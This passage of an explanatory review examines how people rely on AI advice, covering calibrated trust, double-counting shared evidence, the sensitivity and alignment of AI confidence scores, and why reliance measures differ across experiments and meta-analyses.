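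The extra accuracy required a second person, the tie-breaker, to judge between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. Because this compares one person with advice to the combined knowledge of two people, part of the gain may come from the second person rather than from keeping the judgements independent. The result also depended on the tie-breaker's ability, and in the five studies that allowed the comparison, people did better with advice than with a tie-breaker from the weakest third of participants. All the tie-breakers were simulated from the answers of people who had worked alone, and someone who knew that a case was disputed might judge it differently.

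When there was a disagreement, a second person was no more accurate on average than the AI. Applying the tie-breakers' rates of 71% and 47% to the disagreements gives right answers in about 21% of all cases, the same share as always accepting the AI's answer. On the hotel reviews, the formula gives an accuracy of about 70% for the tie-breaking procedure, compared with 87% for the AI alone. Copying the AI would be worse on the book reviews, where people were more accurate than the AI. Copying would also remove the human judgement that the researchers consider essential in fields such as medicine, where someone has to be accountable for the decision.

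## Does calibrated trust lead to appropriate reliance?

Many attempts to improve reliance on AI aim to correct people's trust in it, on the assumption that people who know how reliable an AI is will follow it about as often as they should. Researchers call trust *calibrated* when a person's belief about an AI's reliability matches its actual reliability.

John Lee and Katrina See gave an influential account of this idea in their 2004 review of research on trust in automation. They treated trust as an attitude, in which someone expects a system to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. People tend to misuse a system when they trust it beyond its abilities, and to leave it unused when they trust it too little.

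Lee and See described two other ways trust can fit a system well or badly. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust varies with a system's ability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a bad one. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions or situations instead of the whole system, as when a driver trusts a car's software on a motorway but not in snow.

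Calibrated trust could fail to produce good reliance if trust has little effect on what people do, or if people need to know something that a correct belief about the AI doesn't include.

### Questionnaires, beliefs and behaviour

Some researchers measure trust with a questionnaire that asks how far people agree with statements such as "I can depend on this system". Others ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy, for example by predicting how many of its next 100 recommendations will be right. Still others infer trust from behaviour, usually from how often people accept the AI's advice.

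Of these measures of trust, only a stated belief about accuracy is in the same units as the AI's performance. If someone expects 80 right recommendations out of 100 and the AI gets 80 right, their trust is calibrated. A questionnaire rating of five out of seven doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. A questionnaire can therefore show that one group trusts an AI more than another does, but not that either group trusts it too much.

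Trust inferred from behaviour can't help to predict reliance, because it is already a measure of reliance. Lai and Tan, for example, measured trust by how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement also depends on people's confidence in themselves, so someone who rejects a recommendation may doubt the AI or may just be sure of their own answer.

Raees and Papangelis divide trust slightly differently, into perceived trust, which people report, demonstrated trust, which shows in behaviour, and "actual" trust, which combines the two and also covers why people trust a system. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 included subjective measures alongside the objective ones. They conclude from recent research that trust measures do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

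Trust in an AI may not match reliance on it, for several reasons. People may trust an AI highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice. Others may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Even when trust and reliance rise together, decisions improve only if the AI's advice warrants that reliance. A trust score is also usually a single number for the whole system, while appropriate reliance varies from case to case.

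### Preferring one adviser and following another

Recent experiments on financial advice show how far attitudes and behaviour can diverge. *Ненавидите нейросети* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes three investment experiments that Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, ran with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they preferred financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then looked at the investment options, made a provisional decision, and were randomly assigned a recommendation from a human or an AI. Finally, they could change how much they invested, with real money at stake.

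In all three experiments, AI advice changed people's decisions about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. The researchers suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with how they judge a particular piece of advice.

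Musso and Kappes (2023) earlier presented two experiments of this kind, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and one with 578 people over 26 rounds. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, which seems to cover the same 716 people, also found that participants used AI and human advice similarly even if they preferred human advice.

These experiments measured how much the AI's recommendations influenced people, not whether the recommendations were profitable or accurate. People who distrusted the AI but followed it may have been making good use of sound advice or giving in to bad advice. Random assignment also prevented participants from choosing between a human adviser and an AI. Outside an experiment, someone who prefers human advisers may never ask an AI, so distrust could still reduce reliance.

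In an earlier experiment, Zou and colleagues at Stanford University compared how more than 1,100 online workers used suggestions from an AI and equivalent suggestions from other people. Participants' beliefs about whether humans or AI performed better at the task affected whether they took any notice of a suggestion, but once they did, they used both kinds similarly. Beliefs about performance on a specific task may therefore predict reliance better than general attitudes towards AI do.

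Trust can also be high without having much effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) had participants decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Average donations did not differ between the three conditions, so the chatbots' higher ratings did not come with a larger overall effect. The advice could still have raised some people's donations and lowered others'.

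In other experiments, the source of the advice did change behaviour, though not always in the same direction. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" for the second group. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the reverse. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive had significantly less influence.

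The fund experiment is the most informative of these about appropriate reliance, because it had a right answer. People followed the chatbot whether it steered them towards the good fund or the bad one. Presenting it as a bank's chatbot and disclosing the bank's interest gave people a reason to trust it less, but did not measurably weaken its influence on their choices.

### Right about the average, wrong about the case

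But suppose people did act on their beliefs, and those beliefs were correct. In the 100-image example, someone who knows only that the AI gets 80 images right and they get 70 should always follow the AI, and will score 80. They would still be eight points short of the ideal decision-maker's 88, even though their belief about average accuracy is calibrated.

The AI's average accuracy isn't even the right figure to use in a disagreement. In the example, the AI is right in only 62.5% of disagreements. Hard cases are more common among disagreements, and the person's own answer is evidence too. If the question has two possible answers and the person and the AI make mistakes independently, then:

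odds that the AI is right in a disagreement = odds that the AI is right overall / odds that the person is right overall

An 80%-accurate AI is right four times for every mistake, so its odds of being right are 4. The odds for a 70%-accurate person are about 2.3. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 4 divided by 2.3, or about 1.7, which is a 63% chance. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19, and the chance that the same AI is right in a disagreement falls to about 17%, so the expert should ignore it.

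The next table shows how different beliefs would affect the person's score, assuming they follow the AI in a disagreement whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong.

| Belief | Believed chance AI is right, clear images | Believed chance AI is right, blurred images | Follows the AI on | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 25% | 87.5% | Blurred images | 88 |
| True average for every disagreement | 62.5% | 62.5% | All disagreements | 80 |
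| True average, poor resolution | 55% | 67.5% | All disagreements | 80 |
| Too little trust, but more on blurred images | 45% | 55% | Blurred images | 88 |
| True accuracy for the AI, 85% for themselves | 41% | 41% | No disagreements | 70 |

The person in the last row knows exactly how accurate the AI is but overestimates their own accuracy, so they ignore the AI and lose 18 points. Showing them the AI's track record wouldn't help, since they already know it.

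Calibration is not enough for good reliance, and the person with too little trust shows that it isn't strictly necessary either. On average, they think the AI has a 51% chance of being right in a disagreement, when the true figure is 62.5%, and their estimates for both kinds of image are badly wrong. They still make the same decisions as the ideal decision-maker, because each of their beliefs is on the correct side of 50%.

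This person's success depends on the payoffs. If wrongly switching to the AI's answer were worse than wrongly keeping their own, they might need to be 60% sure before switching. They would then never follow the AI, even on blurred images, where they still should. More accurate beliefs would still lead to good decisions when the payoffs changed.

The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. On the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, most of the loss was discrimination loss, and a better estimate of the AI's average accuracy would probably recover little of it.

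### Counting the same evidence twice

Even someone who knows exactly how accurate they and the AI are can use the AI's advice badly if they don't notice how much information they share with it. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of this mistake, which psychologists call *correlation neglect*.

In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed. Many independent cues bear on the answer, all equally informative. The person averages the cues they have seen, and the AI averages the cues it has. The person then sees the AI's average and gives a final estimate, which is scored by its squared error. The key quantity is the overlap:

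overlap = AI's cues that the person already has / all of the AI's cues

Access to the AI never makes estimates worse for an ideal user, who knows the overlap and discounts the repeated evidence. Access helps more when the AI has more cues, and less when the overlap is larger or the user already knows more.

The biased user also knows how reliable both averages are, so their trust is calibrated. Their only mistake is to treat the two averages as independent, which counts the shared cues twice. The model gives the biased user's average error as:

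expected squared error = 1/T + (2 × overlap × AI's precision) / T²

Precision measures the strength of evidence and is proportional to the number of cues. *T* is the total precision the person thinks they have from their prior knowledge, their own cues and the AI's cues. The first term is the error they would have if all of the AI's evidence were new, and the second is the error added by overlap.

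For example, suppose the person has ten cues and prior knowledge worth another ten. On a scale where prior knowledge alone gives an error of 1, the person's own cues reduce the error to 0.5. The table shows what happens when they get advice from AIs with different numbers of cues. In each case, the person already has two-thirds of the AI's cues.

| AI's cues | New to the person | Person alone | AI alone | Ideal user with AI | Biased user with AI |
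|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.491 | 0.510 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.488 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.438 | 0.469 |

The weakest AI makes the biased user's judgements worse than they would be without it. An ideal user could reduce the error by 0.009 with this AI, but counting two cues twice adds 0.020 to it. With the nine-cue AI, the new information reduces the error by more than the double counting adds, and the biased user does better than either the person or the AI alone. With the 12-cue AI, the biased user still does better than they would alone, but they would do better still by copying the AI.

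If the overlap is below 50%, AI access always helps the biased user. If it is higher, access does harm unless the AI's precision is above a threshold:

threshold = (precision of prior knowledge + precision of person's cues) × (2 × overlap − 1)

In the example, the threshold is 20 × 1/3, or about 6.7 cues. When the overlap is very high (above 75% here), no AI can give the biased user complementary performance, and whichever of the two is stronger does better alone than they do together.

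Improving an AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between its cues and the user's. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI takes in more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the user already has stays about the same. New kinds of data, such as readings from a new sensor, could change that share. Amin and colleagues also conclude that an improving AI will eventually do better alone than with a biased user who never learns to use it better, though in their model it never does better alone than with an ideal user.

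The harm depends on people giving the AI's evidence its full weight, but they often give it less. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research showing that people use good advice less than they could.

Too little trust can make up for double counting, as in Kong and colleagues' model. If the biased user gave the three-cue AI a quarter of full weight, roughly as people did in Kong and colleagues' quiz data, their error would be 0.492 instead of 0.510. At that weight the AI would help them, but correcting their trust would make it harmful.

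How often this happens outside the model is uncertain, because it depends on overlaps that few researchers have measured. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new information from what the person already knows.

### Why a less accurate AI can help more

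To decide case by case whether to rely on an AI, people need some guide to when it is likely to be right. Many AI systems can give a confidence figure with each answer, such as "80% sure". Confidence is calibrated if the AI is right in about 80% of the cases where it shows 80%, and likewise for other figures.

Calibrated confidence can still be useless. If the AI in the 100-image example showed 80% on every image, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between images. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore distinguish calibration from *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about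 which answers are right, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Developers can often correct poor calibration after training by rescaling the model's confidence scores. Rescaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it doesn't improve sensitivity. Improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

Sensitivity can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time. If an AI is 66% accurate but its confidence carries no information, their best policy is to always follow it and score 66%. Now suppose a second AI is only 55% accurate but shows high confidence exactly when it is right. The person should follow it when it is confident, which gives 55 right answers in 100 cases, and use their own answer in the other 45. If they are also right in 55% of those, they add about 25 right answers and score about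 80%.

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. The researchers assigned each person to one of five AIs.

The last column below shows an ideal user's score, calculated with Li and Steyvers' formula, assuming the user has a 55% chance of being right on each trial without AI help.

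| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice | Ideal user, 55% accurate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Among the four equally accurate AIs, people did better the more sensitive the AI's confidence was. People who used the 55%-accurate AI did significantly better than those who used any of the three less sensitive 66%-accurate AIs. Alone, these people and their AI were each right a little over half the time, but together they were right 78% of the time.

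People did well in this experiment, but the conditions were favourable. They saw the right answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant. Participants in the used-car and re-arrest experiments got no such feedback while using the AI. Each group in this experiment had only 21 to 23 people, although each person made 100 decisions.

The trade-off may also be less common among real AI systems. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of older language models on a reading-comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and sensitivity, so the more accurate models were usually more sensitive too. Some versions of Llama were exceptions, with low accuracy and high sensitivity. Sensitivity also makes little difference to someone who is nearly always wrong, because that person should follow the AI whatever its confidence.

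Li and Steyvers cite several studies in which better calibration improved people's decisions with AI, and a 2022 study in which it did not. Such exceptions may occur because people often discount advice, so an AI that overstates its confidence could bring them closer to giving its advice the right weight. The same overstatement would mislead people who take the AI's stated confidence at face value.

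### Confidence and what the person already knows

A confidence figure describes the AI's chance of being right across everyone who uses it and every case it sees. A person with their own information needs to know how likely the AI is to be right given what they already think. In a 2023 paper on *human-aligned calibration*, Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez showed that even when an AI's confidence is calibrated, the best policy may require people to trust its lower figures more than its higher ones.

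In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 100 patients a 60% chance of having a disease and another 100 patients a 70% chance. Both figures are calibrated, because 60 patients in the first group and 70 in the second have the disease. A doctor has also examined each patient and formed an opinion.

| Doctor's opinion | AI shows 60% | AI shows 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Probably healthy | 20 of 50 ill | no patients |
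| Unsure | 40 of 50 ill | 20 of 50 ill |
| Almost certainly ill | no patients | 50 of 50 ill |

Half of the patients in the 70% group are so obviously ill that the doctor doesn't need the AI. Only 40% of the remaining patients in that group are ill. Among patients the doctor is unsure about, those given the lower figure by the AI are therefore twice as likely to be ill as those given the higher one.

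Suppose the doctor should treat anyone who is more likely than not to be ill. If the doctor treats the patients they are unsure about only when the AI shows 70%, they will make the wrong decision for 70 of the 100. If they treat only those for whom it shows 60%, they will make 30 wrong decisions. Few people are likely to discover that the higher figure means a lower chance of illness in this group, and to act on that against the natural reading of the numbers.

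Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define confidence as *aligned* when this reversal doesn't happen. They prove that with aligned confidence, there is always a best policy under which people trust higher figures at least as much as lower ones. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the AI would then show 80% and 40% for the two groups of unsure patients, and the doctor could use those figures as they are. Their tests on data from four tasks suggest that this kind of calibration can improve decisions.

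The adjustment requires data on how confident people are before they see the advice. Without a sequential protocol, developers would have to estimate that confidence, and an estimate based on the average doctor could still mislead a doctor whose judgement is unusually good or poor.

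## When can reliance figures from different studies be compared?

The person's figures in the 100-image example depend partly on which images they saw. Suppose researchers test the same person, with the same AI, on 100 new images. The two again agree on 60 images and get 55 of them right. But they now disagree on 32 clear images and 8 blurred ones, instead of 16 clear and 24 blurred.

Nothing else changes. The person still follows the AI on half of the clear disagreements and five-sixths of the blurred ones. The AI is still right in a quarter of the clear disagreements and seven-eighths of the blurred ones.

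### The same person on two sets of images

| | Mostly blurred disagreements | Mostly clear disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 80 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 |
| Person with AI | 81 | 77 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 88 | 86 |
| Value of complementation | 8 | 6 |
| RAIR | 78% | 66% |
| RSR | 43% | 49% |
| d′ | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Q | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Reliance level | 70% | 57% |
| Appropriate reliance level | 60% | 20% |
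| Reliance loss | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.625 | 0.28 |

Every figure for the person changes, although they treat each type of image the same way as before. RAIR covers the cases where the AI could correct the person's mistake. The person usually follows the AI on blurred images, which make up 21 of those 25 cases in the mostly blurred set but only 7 of 15 in the mostly clear set. d′ falls while *Q* rises, so the person appears to have become worse at using advice by one measure and better by the other.

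The practical conclusions also reverse. With the mostly blurred set, researchers would report that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, and that most of the remaining loss comes from following the AI on the wrong images. With the mostly clear set, they would report that the person does better without the AI, and that most of the loss comes from following it too often. A general warning that reduced the person's reliance to the appropriate level would lower their score on the mostly blurred set, as shown earlier, but raise it from 77 to 78.9 on the mostly clear set.

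Each of these summary figures describes a person, an AI and a set of cases together, rather than the person alone. For each type of image, the rate at which the person follows the AI stays constant, and so does the resulting loss. Compared with the ideal decision-maker, they lose on average a quarter of a right answer on each disagreement over a clear image, and an eighth on each disagreement over a blurred one.

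Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on a set of measures so that readers can compare studies. This would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because both columns of the table already use the same formulas.

### What normalisation achieves

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the value of complementation. On the resulting scale, 0 is the score of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, and 1 is the ideal decision-maker's score.

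Dividing by the value of complementation removes differences between studies in the unit of payoff and in the number of cases on which the person and the AI agree. The ratios are the same whether a right answer earns one point or ten cents. Adding 900 images on which the person and the AI agree would shrink the gap between the person and the ideal decision-maker from 7 percentage points to 0.7, but it would shrink the value of complementation per image by the same factor, so the ratios would not change.

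Normalisation doesn't remove the effect of the case mix, and it can exaggerate it. Suppose the 40 disagreements consist of 38 clear images and two blurred ones. The person would then score 83.75 alone and the ideal decision-maker 85.25, so the value of complementation would be only 1.5. The person would lose 9.3 right answers through excessive reliance, a modest increase from 7.3 in the mostly clear set. But the reliance loss would rise from 1.22 to 6.2, mainly because it is calculated by dividing by the value of complementation, which is now so small.

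A small denominator also magnifies estimation errors. Suppose a person loses two points. If the value of complementation is 8, overestimating or underestimating it by one point gives a ratio of 0.22 or 0.29. If the value is 1.5, the same errors give a ratio of 0.8 or 4.

The hotel-review experiment has this problem because the AI was so much better than the people it advised. By the rough estimate given earlier, a score of 94% was possible, only seven points above the AI's own, and people who saw the heatmap fell about 21 points short of it. Their total loss was therefore about three times the value of complementation. If only half of those seven points were attainable, the ratio would be about five for the same decisions.

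Averaging such ratios across studies can therefore be misleading. The person's reliance losses on the three sets of images are 0.25, 1.22 and 6.2, which average 2.6. Dividing the total number of right answers lost by the total value of complementation instead gives 1.2, which depends less on the set where little could be gained.

### Reweighting to a common case mix

Researchers can remove the effect of the case mix if they know the type of each case. They choose a common mix, such as 20 clear and 20 blurred disagreements, and give each case a weight:

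weight = share of this type in the common mix / share of this type in the study

In the mostly blurred set, each clear image then counts as 1.25 images and each blurred one as 0.83. In the mostly clear set, each clear image counts as 0.625 and each blurred one as 2.5. After weighting, both sets give a score of 80, an RAIR of 76%, an RSR of 45%, a reliance loss of 0.33 and a discrimination loss of 0.42. These figures should match because the same person behaves in the same way in both sets.

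The weights have to be applied to individual cases before calculating a ratio. When the AI is right and the person starts out wrong, the person corrects the mistake 50% of the time on clear images and 83% of the time on blurred ones. Averaging those percentages gives 67%, but the correct figure is 76%, because most of the mistakes the AI could correct are on blurred images. The ideal and constrained benchmarks also need recalculating for the new mix.

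This example weights only the disagreements to keep the arithmetic simple. In practice, researchers would weight all the cases by type, because they can't know which ones will produce a disagreement until people have answered.

Medical researchers use the same approach to predict how a treatment would work outside the trial that tested it. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, explain that this requires each trial participant's treatment, outcome and relevant characteristics, but only the characteristics of people in the new population. Similarly, a hospital could estimate how an AI would affect its own doctors' accuracy by using a published experiment and a count of its own clear and blurred scans.

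The method assumes that every type of case in the new setting also occurs in the study, and that people respond to each type in the same way in both settings. If the study had no blurred images, for example, no weighting could make up for their absence. Dahabreh and colleagues call the medical equivalent of the second assumption strong and untestable, so researchers have to defend it using what they know about the subject.

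The second assumption is doubtful for AI advice. The AI in the example is right on 80 images in the mostly blurred set but only 70 in the mostly clear one. Someone who noticed the extra mistakes might start to ignore it on both types of image. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether a formula for combining human and AI estimates, fitted on some topics, would work on a topic that was left out. The results varied widely between topics. On one set of forecasting questions, poorer results sometimes coincided with a large change in how human and AI forecasts were related.

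Whether figures from different studies can be compared also depends on who took part. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) demonstrates reweighting on a simulated experiment in which AI helps programmers find defects and the benefit depends on their years of experience. If the volunteers are mostly beginners, the average result won't apply to a company of experienced programmers unless researchers adjust for the difference in experience.

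Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. In the mostly clear set, half of the weighted result comes from eight blurred images. By a standard approximation, the 40 weighted disagreements carry as much information as about 26 unweighted ones. A fair comparison needs more data when the two studies differ more.

### When researchers choose the AI's accuracy

Many researchers set the AI's accuracy by choosing which cases to include. The accuracy was 50%, 58%, 60% and 75% in four of the experiments discussed in this section. This choice can determine whether a display seems to help, or whether people seem to do better than the AI.

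In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw the fullest display of the AI's advice were 5.1 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the simplest. Their published figures imply that the fullest display raised acceptance of right advice from about 68% to 77% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from about 44% to 36%. Because the AI was right about three-quarters of the cars, the gain from accepting more right advice outweighed the harm from rejecting less wrong advice. If the AI were right half the time, the same rates of acceptance and rejection would make both groups about 56% accurate. If it were right less than about 46% of the time, the fullest display would make people less accurate than the simplest.

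In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected ten LSAT questions so that the AI was right on six. One group, which saw explanations written by a language model, chose the right answer 89.2% of the time when the AI was right and 47.5% of the time when it was wrong. The group's overall accuracy was 72.5%, more than 12 points above the AI's 60%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have scored about 85%, five points below the AI. With the same 89.2% and 47.5% rates, people do better than the AI only when its accuracy is below about 81%.

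Both calculations assume that people would respond the same way to a better or worse AI, which may not be true. They still show why researchers should report the AI's accuracy alongside any claim of complementary performance, and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

### Why matching the accuracy isn't enough

Two studies can use equally accurate AI systems and still give very different results. Cohen and colleagues also tested people on RAVEN puzzles, in which they had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern, and again selected items so that the AI was right on six out of ten. They found no significant differences between the types of help on these puzzles. People who saw the AI's probability for each option had the highest accuracy, at 60.5%. On the law-school questions, the same kind of help gave the lowest accuracy, at 47.0%, and explanations written by a language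 model were significantly better than every alternative, including explanations written by experts.

The results from the two tasks were not interchangeable, even though the AI's accuracy was fixed at 60% on both. One possible reason is that people can check the argument in a law-school question against a written explanation, while a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check. But the reason is still unclear, because each group had only 20 people and the tasks also used different AI systems.

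The AI's mistakes can also follow different patterns. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person worked with two AI systems, one trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. The researchers selected cases so that each system gave 30 right and 30 wrong recommendations.

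| | AI trained on balanced data | AI trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the cases shown | 50% | 50% |
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |
| RSR | 58% | 75% |

The same people corrected more than half of their mistakes with one AI and about an eighth with the other. von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the systematic error and stopped relying on the AI, even when it was right. Participants had also read that dengue was very rare in Europe, so they had good reason to doubt an AI that kept diagnosing it. Comparing dengue recommendations only with other dengue recommendations might account for part of the gap, but not for any general loss of confidence in the AI.

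A result based on a small number of questions may also not hold for other questions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed 65,840 answers from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which had reported complementary performance on all three of its tasks. They treated the questions as a random sample of those the original study could have used. The result still held for the two review-classification tasks, but not for the 20 law-school questions. With more participants, the study would have measured performance on those 20 questions more precisely, but it still wouldn't have shown how people would do on others.

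Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Participants differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some tasks almost as much as they differed in judgement. A person who defers readily will do well with an accurate AI and badly with a poor one, so even the ranking of participants may change when researchers use a different AI.

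### Averages, missing values, pay and protocol

RAIR and RSR can also differ between studies because of how researchers average them. Researchers can combine everyone's decisions and calculate one ratio, or calculate a ratio for each person and take the mean. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, one who never accepts a correction and one who always does. If each has one mistake that the AI could correct, both methods give an RAIR of 50%. If the person who accepts corrections has two such mistakes, the combined ratio rises to 67%, while the mean of the individual ratios stays at 50%. Combining decisions gives weaker participants more weight in RAIR and stronger participants more weight in RSR.

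An individual's ratio can be undefined. Someone who never starts out wrong when the AI is right has an RAIR of zero divided by zero. Casolin and colleagues set such values to 50%, which they regard as neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. In their experiment on identifying birds, each person saw seven images on which the AI was right. Someone who gets 90% of such images right alone has a 48% chance of getting all seven right. If everyone in a group were this accurate and accepted 30% of the corrections they were offered, the group's reported RAIR would be about 40%, because nearly half of the individual values would be set to 50%. In an experiment ten times as long, almost nobody would have an undefined value, and the same group would have an RAIR of about 30%.

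The protocol determines which figures researchers can calculate. Cohen and colleagues used a concurrent protocol for the law-school task, so they had no initial judgements from which to calculate RSR. Their "error recovery rate", the share of all wrong recommendations on which people found the right answer, was 47.5% in the best group. The bird experiment recorded initial judgements, and its group without explanations had an RSR of 88.8%. RSR counts only the cases where people already had the right answer, while error recovery also includes those where they would have been wrong anyway, so we can't conclude that people were nearly twice as good at resisting bad advice about birds.

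Rewards can vary even within a study. In the bird experiment, 95 online workers earned five cents for each correct final answer, while 133 psychology students received course credit and 46 other people received a coffee voucher, however well they did. In the diagnosis experiment, von Felten and colleagues promised a bonus of up to 50 pence for accuracy but paid it to everyone. The promise, not the payment, could have affected people's effort, so researchers should report both.

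### What meta-analyses can compare

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. Its search of 5,126 papers found 106 experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

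Comparing a human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone is close to testing whether the pair beat the rational baseline. The meta-analysis could therefore show whether combining people with AI was worthwhile on the measures researchers chose, but not how much better people could have done with the information they had. The same shortfall could mean that people missed a large possible gain or that there was hardly anything to gain. The meta-analysis also couldn't distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong cases.

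Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine results measured on different scales, but it doesn't make those results equivalent. The standard deviation of people's scores depends partly on how many questions they answered. Suppose that in two studies, people with AI average 70%, five percentage points below the AI alone, and their true abilities have a standard deviation of five points. With 15 questions per person, chance adds a lot of spread to the scores, so the standardised difference is only about 0.39. With 500 questions, it is about 0.93. The experiments in the meta-analysis varied this much in length, and Vaccaro and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with differences in participants and incentives.

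The results also varied with whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Part of this pattern could arise without any difference in judgement. Suppose people adopt the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, the averages that *Beyond AI advice* found across ten datasets. If the person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the person will score 80% with the AI's help, the same as alone. If we swap the two accuracies, the person will score about 75%, five points below the AI. People respond to advice in the same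 way in both cases, but they score below the better of the two only when that is the AI, because they don't follow it often enough.

This can't explain every result. Vaccaro and colleagues' own example comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), which used one design for several tasks. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and together they scored 90%. To reach 90%, people must have been good at telling when the AI was wrong. But the researchers chose ten of each participant's 30 cases from groups where the AI did especially badly, and some participants read descriptions of those weaknesses. The gain might be smaller on an ordinary selection of photographs.

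*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, again found that people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. That figure comes from 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without eight outliers. The gap is larger than in their earlier estimate, but this doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI, because the two estimates have overlapping margins of error and cover almost entirely different studies. A stronger AI could also widen the gap even if people responded to its advice exactly as before.

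The earlier analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while *AutoAnalysis* found that people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. But experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. They also warn that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale doesn't make gains in them equally valuable.

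### What a study should publish

In their earlier meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues called for standards that would make studies easier to compare. These included shared benchmark tasks, stated quality thresholds and incentives, common names for ways of working with AI, and defined measures of performance. They also proposed a public repository for raw data, code and records of each interaction. The table lists the minimum data that researchers should publish from studies of reliance, and what each item makes possible.

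| Data | Comparisons it allows |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and people with AI, on the same cases | Whether the pair did better than either alone |
| Final accuracy, separately for right and wrong advice | How people would do with a more or less accurate AI, if they responded in the same way |
| True answer, initial judgement, recommendation and final decision for every trial, with codes for the participant and the case | RAIR, RSR and d′ by the same formula in every study, and whether a result is likely to hold for new cases |
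| What participants saw on each case, including the AI's confidence | Reliance and discrimination loss, and results for a common case mix |
| How researchers chose the cases, and how common each type is in practice | Expected results in everyday use |
| Scoring rule, promised pay and what participants knew about the AI | Losses under the same payoffs, and whether participants could have avoided them |
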